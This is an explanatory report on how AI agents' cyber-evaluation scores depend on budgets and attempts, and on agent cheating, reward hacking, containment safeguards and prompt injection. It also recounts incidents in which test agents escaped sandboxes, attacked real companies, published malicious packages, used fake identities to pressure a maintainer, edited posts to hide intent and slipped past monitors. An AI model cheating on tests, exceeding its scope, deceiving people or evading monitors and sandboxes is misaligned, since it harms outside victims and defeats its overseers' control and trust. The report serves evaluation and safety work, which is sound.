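
In April AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. These ranges are harder to standardise, because two human defenders may react differently to the same alarm, and an automated defender may have weaknesses that an agent learns to exploit.

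Simulations can also make an attack harder than it would be in practice. Lin and colleagues point out that most real breaches involve methods such as reusing stolen passwords, deceiving users or exploiting unpatched flaws. Zero Energy had no real employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that large organisations accumulate. A real company would give an attacker more to search through, but also more ways to get in.

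## Why a single score can mislead

An agent's score depends on the evaluation as well as on the model. The score can understate the model's capability if the evaluator stops runs too early or allows only one attempt, and overstate it if the answers have leaked or the agent finds a way to pass the check without doing the task. Both errors can affect the same set of results.

### How the score changes with the budget

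Researchers call the computation a model uses while it works on a task "test-time compute", to distinguish it from the computation used in training. For agents, evaluators usually measure it in tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, let agents run far beyond the usual limits and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

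S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

Suppose four of five runs succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. An evaluator who stops every run at 2.5 million tokens reports a score of 20 percent. With a limit of 10 million the score is 40 percent, and with 50 million it is 80 percent. If the success rate is still rising at the limit, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

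Tight token limits did little harm to older models' scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the models in a joint testing exercise stopped improving before 1 million tokens on Cybench and another set of capture-the-flag tasks. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later tested ten models on 71 such tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

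In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each, so gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget to 100 million tokens. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, but an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

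Irregular proposed using cost per success, the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, to help set the token budget. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point gives the cheapest successes, but an evaluator who stops there may miss the hardest tasks a model can do.

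The budget also changes a model's time horizon. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80 percent horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's May 2026 suite takes 12 hours. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the rate of progress also depends on the budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about 2.9.

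Longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person an hour would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That rises much faster than the fitted relationship, so it is only a rough guide.

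A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

Extra tokens add little on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. On two software tests, going beyond the largest budgets in common use added about one point or less, because those budgets were already in the millions. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

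### One long run or several attempts

An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. At a 30 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, and at that rate the chance is 89 percent. Repeated attempts thus greatly reduce the relative difference between two models whose single-run scores are 20 and 30 percent. Ten runs are also too few to measure the success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 7 percent, at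 which ten more attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, that is about 6 in a million. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports p^k because a bank needs its agent to work every time. An attacker may need only one success, as long as the failures do not alert anyone or lock an account.

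Both formulas require independent attempts at the same task, with the same probability of success each time, so they do not apply to a success rate averaged over different tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 60 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 30 percent, but ten attempts at each task would solve only about half of them, not the 97 percent calculated from that average.

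*CWE-bench* (2026) gives agents 250 tasks that involve repairing security weaknesses, with four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, sometimes on 44 and never on 68, so it solved 72.8 percent at least once. At least 59.6 percent of its individual attempts must have succeeded. With that average, the formula would predict that it solved over 97 percent of the tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 132 tasks and sometimes on 66, so it solved 79.2 percent at least once. Which model did better depends on whether a user needs consistent success or only one success in four attempts.

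McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget. The table gives averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The ten short runs count as solving a task if any one of them solved it.

| Test | Total budget | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million tokens | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
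| TerminalBench (work in a shell) | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 30 million | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the budget helped most on questions that need no tools. On the other three tests, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the largest budgets, because a run has to be long enough to make progress. In an extreme example, attacking The Last Ones with 100 million tokens in total, none of the models AISI tested would have completed the attack in ten runs of 10 million, while one long run had a chance.

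Obtaining the ten-run column's scores in practice also requires somebody who can recognise the right answer among the ten. This is often easy in an attack, since the attacker either gets access or doesn't. But a patient with ten different medical answers can't tell which is correct, so the large gain on HealthBench would be hard to obtain.

### Reward hacking and cheating

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. It overlaps with cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a route the task was not meant to permit. An agent that looks up a forbidden solution cheats even if the grader has no flaw. AISI applies the label without assuming the model intended to deceive anyone.

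AISI used a separate language model, the monitor, to flag cheating in runs on its capture-the-flag tasks, which allow models to hack only the systems in scope. The monitor read each run's actions and reasoning. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. It may still have missed cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

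| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 points. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more.

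Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer and attacking systems other than the target, in one case AISI's own infrastructure. The table counts attempts, most of which may have failed. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to their knowledge no successful cheating remains in them. AISI's scores are therefore probably not inflated by anything like 8 to 14 percent, but an evaluator who records only captured flags cannot rule out such inflation.

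Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was permitted, and may have misunderstood the rules.

The reasoning that models write as they work is not reliable evidence either. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, wrote none for 87 percent of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 percent of cases. In other runs, the written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it. Such reasoning is good evidence that the model had registered the rule, but its absence does not show that a run was honest.

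### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

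| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating run as a failure, METR's usual practice, assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, although it may never have tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that influence the estimate most. It would also favour the model if it tended to cheat on tasks it could not otherwise solve.

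METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have reached a very different conclusion about the same runs from one who saw only the 270-hour figure.

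METR believes that a model's cheating rate can also depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the task. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, their scores would be easier to interpret, but METR had already warned that a drop in visible misbehaviour could mean models had learned to evade detection.

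### Leaked answers and exposed flags

Benchmark answers can leak into a model's training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. An agent can also find answers during the test, even if the task was written after the model was trained. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its older evaluation records for such cases. GPT-5 had used published flags or walkthroughs to solve Cybench tasks in three instances, and o3 had done so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had twice read a later version of the software that included the developers' fix for the bug. Agents had also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible to them.

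CAISI found grading flaws too. In a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, several models produced the required effect on the server, such as making it stop responding, without using the intended vulnerability. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

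Web access can raise a score substantially. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which adding web search raised an agent's success rate on competition tasks from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. Several of the submitted flags came from public solutions, but some of the gain may have been legitimate, since human testers also look things up.

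In an August 2026 study, Milner and colleagues examined how agents had obtained their flags. Six models made 1,435 attempts at 240 tasks from four benchmarks, including Cybench. For each run, the researchers' software put every action and its result in order, found where the flag first appeared, and checked whether a real attack on the target had come before it. Language models from two companies judged the runs separately. Security researchers then judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without a demonstrated attack.

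The agents recovered 1,056 flags, of which 72.9 percent followed an attack the agent had carried out. For another 10.9 percent, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning, and a person confirmed the derivation. The remaining 171 flags (16.2 percent) had neither kind of support.

In 151 of the 171 cases, the model could see the flag in the task environment without carrying out the attack, which is mainly a fault in the task. Only 17 involved an answer that the model remembered or looked up. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. A benchmark that only compares flags would have recorded this as a successful attack.

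The unsupported share ranged from 8.6 percent on one benchmark to 31 percent on Cybench. When the researchers counted only flags that followed an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percent. This criterion is stricter than necessary, because it also rejects flags that agents correctly derived. The models' ranking also changed, although with only six models a few tasks can change the order.

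Some models' scores in the study may also be too low, because Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3 and counted it as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task with a larger budget.

A simple keyword search on the command that first produced the flag could not separate supported flags from unsupported ones. It marked 28 percent of the supported flags as suspicious and 29 percent of the unsupported ones. The same command can reflect careful analysis in one run and luck in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

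### Cheating that spreads between agents

Evaluators usually test one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams and can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether working this way changes how often they cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

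When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file with each member's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. In another, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68 percent when the file also recorded that auditors had later overturned the decision. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when the file showed it as accepted.

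An accepted cheat may act as permission to cheat, and it also shows a method that works. The experiments give some support to both explanations. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, with no example to copy. But many agents copied cheats that the file marked as rejected, which is hard to explain as permission.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. None of these agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But in a different experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen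 one.

These rates don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and no honest solution could pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, because the model and its basic instructions stayed the same while its cheating rate went from a few percent of runs to nearly all of them. A low rate in solo tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a team. The repeated-attempts formula also doesn't apply to agents that read each other's submissions, because their attempts aren't independent.

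### What an evaluator should publish

To interpret a score, a reader first needs to know the budget in tokens, steps, time and money, and whether the score was still rising at the limit. Ideally the evaluator publishes the whole curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing two generations of models over the same range of budgets, since a single small budget can hide most of the newer model's advantage.

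A score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task and on whether it reports the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the share solved every time. Results for individual tasks let readers calculate all three. They also show where a newer model does worse than its predecessor, which AISI found on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

The description of the harness should include the tools, the method of shortening long histories, the exact instructions and any feedback the model receives during the run. Feedback can change a score considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly added 25 points if they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if they were not.

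Evaluators should also state what internet access the agent had. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned that others ran it without access only when it read the transcripts they had posted. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Its earlier Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags, so some of the behaviour it had found broke no stated rule.

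Evaluators should report whether the developer's safeguards were on. They should also count refused tasks separately, because a model's own refusals can lower its score even with the safeguards off.

A report should explain who or what reviewed the transcripts, how many runs they flagged and how those runs affected the score. CAISI uses several language models as reviewers, gives them the intended solution and has people check what they flag. If the score depends heavily on how cheating is treated, the evaluator can publish the alternative scores side by side, as METR did. Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders repeat the review, but those from cyber tests may contain working attacks. CAISI suggests releasing a representative subset, or at least the settings and the review method.

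METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

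## How a running agent is kept within its limits

Most cheating on a test affects only the score, but in July 2026 agents running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked computers and people outside their assigned exercises. One group broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Like other agents, these acted through tool calls, and a harness can refuse a call or limit what it can reach.

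### Between a tool call and the world

Suppose a company hires a tester to examine its web shop, and the tester gives the job to an agent. The scope covers two servers. The agent finds the address of a third server, which belongs to the company's payment provider, and makes a tool call to connect to it.

The easiest safeguard to add is a written scope in the prompt, including the permitted targets and actions. It works only if the model complies, and the wording matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim turns out to be false, the agent may conclude that anything it can reach is part of the exercise, whereas an instruction still applies. A written scope also makes a test somewhat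 less realistic, because real attackers have no such limits and a list of targets can hint at the intended route.

With a permission prompt, the harness waits for a person to approve the call. The tester would probably notice the unfamiliar address and refuse. But 400 calls at 15 seconds each take 100 minutes to review, and people stop reading prompts they nearly always approve. Codex has an "auto-review" mode, where a second model checks calls that need extra permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. This saves time, but the second model can also misjudge a call.

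Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent might have an account that can place test orders but not issue refunds, which limits the damage whatever the model decides. Somebody has to work out in advance what the agent will need, and a missing permission can stop legitimate work. Sharing one account among many agents is easier, but then they all have the same access.

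When an agent starts programs, a sandbox isolates them from the rest of the machine. Stronger isolation usually takes more computing power and setup work. Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have each model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A sandbox may also reveal more to the agent than its operators expect. AISI reported in April 2026 that a sandboxed agent had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

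Network restrictions determine which addresses the sandbox can reach. A rule that allows only the two servers in scope would block the connection to the payment provider even if the model ignored its instructions and the tester wasn't watching. The same rule also stops the agent from downloading tools or looking anything up online, so a test may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model. Operators sometimes allow access to a single internal service that supplies software packages, but the agent might be able to get out of the sandbox through any such service.

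A live monitor is a program or another model that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, during the run and can block a call. It needs a very low rate of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless calls and ends the run whenever it flags one, it will end 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent, of harmless runs with 300 calls. A less sensitive monitor would end fewer harmless runs but let more harmful calls through.

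Investigators need logs to find out what an agent did and whom to warn, but logs don't prevent anything. Storing them is easy compared with the work of reading them.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A model receives its user's instructions and its tools' output as one sequence of tokens in its context window. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in source code, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Training can make a model better at ignoring such instructions, but nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from information.

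Agents that do security testing are especially exposed to planted instructions because much of what they read comes from systems that somebody else controls. A written scope is weak protection, since the model reads it in the same context as the planted instructions and may follow those instead. Least privilege and network restrictions are more reliable. If an agent can't read customer records or reach outside addresses, it can't send the records to a stranger, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

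Text can also redirect an agent when nobody planted it maliciously. OpenAI lists messages between its own test agents among the causes of the Hugging Face incident.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model, trained partly for persistence and collaboration, was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests and outputs likely to assist an attack. The agents ran with generic instructions instead of Codex's usual ones, which encourage a model to stay within bounds.

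OpenAI did not intend the agents to have internet access, but they could reach an internal package service that had flaws nobody knew about. The company also missed several warnings. In late May, a team noticed that agents in training were leaving messages for one another in the service and had reached the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

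The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production data-processing workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account at another company for storage and took over a customer's application running on a cloud service.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure set off an alert, and on 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research environment and moved the agents' workloads into stronger sandboxes, at first without outgoing network access. On 25 July it stopped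 training and running the research model. Its longer-term plan includes several independent barriers and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

### The four cases Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reading the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

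All four cases came from capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were in scope. The internet was in fact reachable because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The cyber classifiers were off.

| Model | What it did | What it made of signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
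| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took data from it | Recognised the company as real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, then realised it was not and stopped |
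| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it flags a call, the classifier blocks it before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's new rules for outside testers require a sandbox without internet access by default, a check of that setting before every evaluation, a written scope and live monitoring. The company also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. The Opus 4.6 case suggests also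 giving the agent a reliable way to stop.

### AISI's 19 out-of-scope actions

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, differs from the other two accounts because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope.

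AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

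Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. A single early decision may therefore account for some of the later cases.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the day AISI published its report.

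### How much the set-up explains

In July, Anthropic called its first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits (AISI, 2026). There were good reasons for this view. The models had received false information about their environment, cyber ranges often contain realistic details, and one fictional company had the same name as a real one. None of the intrusions would have happened if Irregular's machines had been offline.

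The set-up explains much less about the other two incidents. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they reached it anyway. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but deceiving a software maintainer goes beyond downloading a tool. A faulty environment gives an agent the opportunity to do harm, but the agent could still stop when it reaches a stranger's computer.

### Impossible tasks and rewards for persistence

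OpenAI's evidence about difficult tasks is stronger. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised message system. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

The comparison does not prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the messages. AISI found that some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. But persistence under pressure fits what OpenAI found in the research model's training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got access to the original and copied it, and the training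 process rewarded the result. Agents also probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs that produced the model went on.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though flawed environments made up far more of this training than they would of normal training. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its normal training environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat.

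Agents attacking outsiders do not look like a rare problem. OpenAI attributes its incident to a rare combination of events, and some of the details were certainly unusual, but Anthropic and AISI found agents doing the same in quite different environments within a few weeks.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when it was relying mainly on their written reasoning. Its new assessment describes two failures of judgement, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when that could cause harm).

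The evidence came partly from rerunning the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, with some of the text changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. In another test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual tool results from the incident without the preceding history. They were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems than the model had been during the run, so the model's ability to recognise a real system was not the main problem.

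Other models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 assumed without checking that the real company was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision may have been luck.

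Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it's unclear how well either figure predicts behavior on a real network.

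AISI's October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports the September diagnosis. The researchers recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

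Anthropic published its own study of the AISI incident on the same day, 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. In September the company had stressed that Claude made no attempt to conceal its actions in the four cases it had found. That was not true of the AISI run, in which the agent invented identities and edited its posts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI still disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

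The September diagnosis is more convincing than the July one because it is based on experiments that changed the evidence given to the model. It is also less flattering to the company that published it. The set-up still matters, since a closed network would have protected the victims whatever the models concluded.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Newer models do not always do better on such tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders when told only to complete a cyber evaluation. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra went out of scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) reports that Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software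 that other people use, in 29.2% of the simulations.

OpenAI nevertheless reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's statement summarises a range of alignment tests, while AISI chose a scenario close to the July incidents and switched off the classifiers. OpenAI later added, in a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

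The 29.2 percent rate is mainly useful for comparing Astra with earlier models in the same simulations, and as a warning that the July behaviour was not confined to one model. It is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use.

### From tests to ordinary use

In the July tests, the agents had instructions to attack something, ran without cyber classifiers and often worked for many hours, unlike in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often agents attacked systems outside their ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the usual Codex harness and instructions cut this rate to less than 1 percent of the rate with the generic instructions. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

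Anthropic ran similar checks on its three main cases. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic permission checks in products like Claude Code would have blocked two. These results are a good reason not to apply the test rates directly to ordinary products. But both companies were testing their own safeguards against incidents they already knew about, and a blocked agent may look for another route. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some failures. If one run in ten went out of scope before, one in a thousand still would.

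Some safeguards can fail for the same reason as the model. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A network rule, by contrast, applies regardless of what the model argues. Three barriers that each failed independently 10 percent of the time would all fail together in one case out of a thousand, but the combined protection is much weaker if one bad argument can defeat two of them.

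Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. One of OpenAI's own records gives reason for caution. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but after a long search for a solution it tried, and failed, to break into the package service to get access. This happened in training, with a different company's model, so it does not show how often a released product would do the same. But missing files and broken tools are common in office work, and a model that treats every obstacle as part of the task could behave the same way there.

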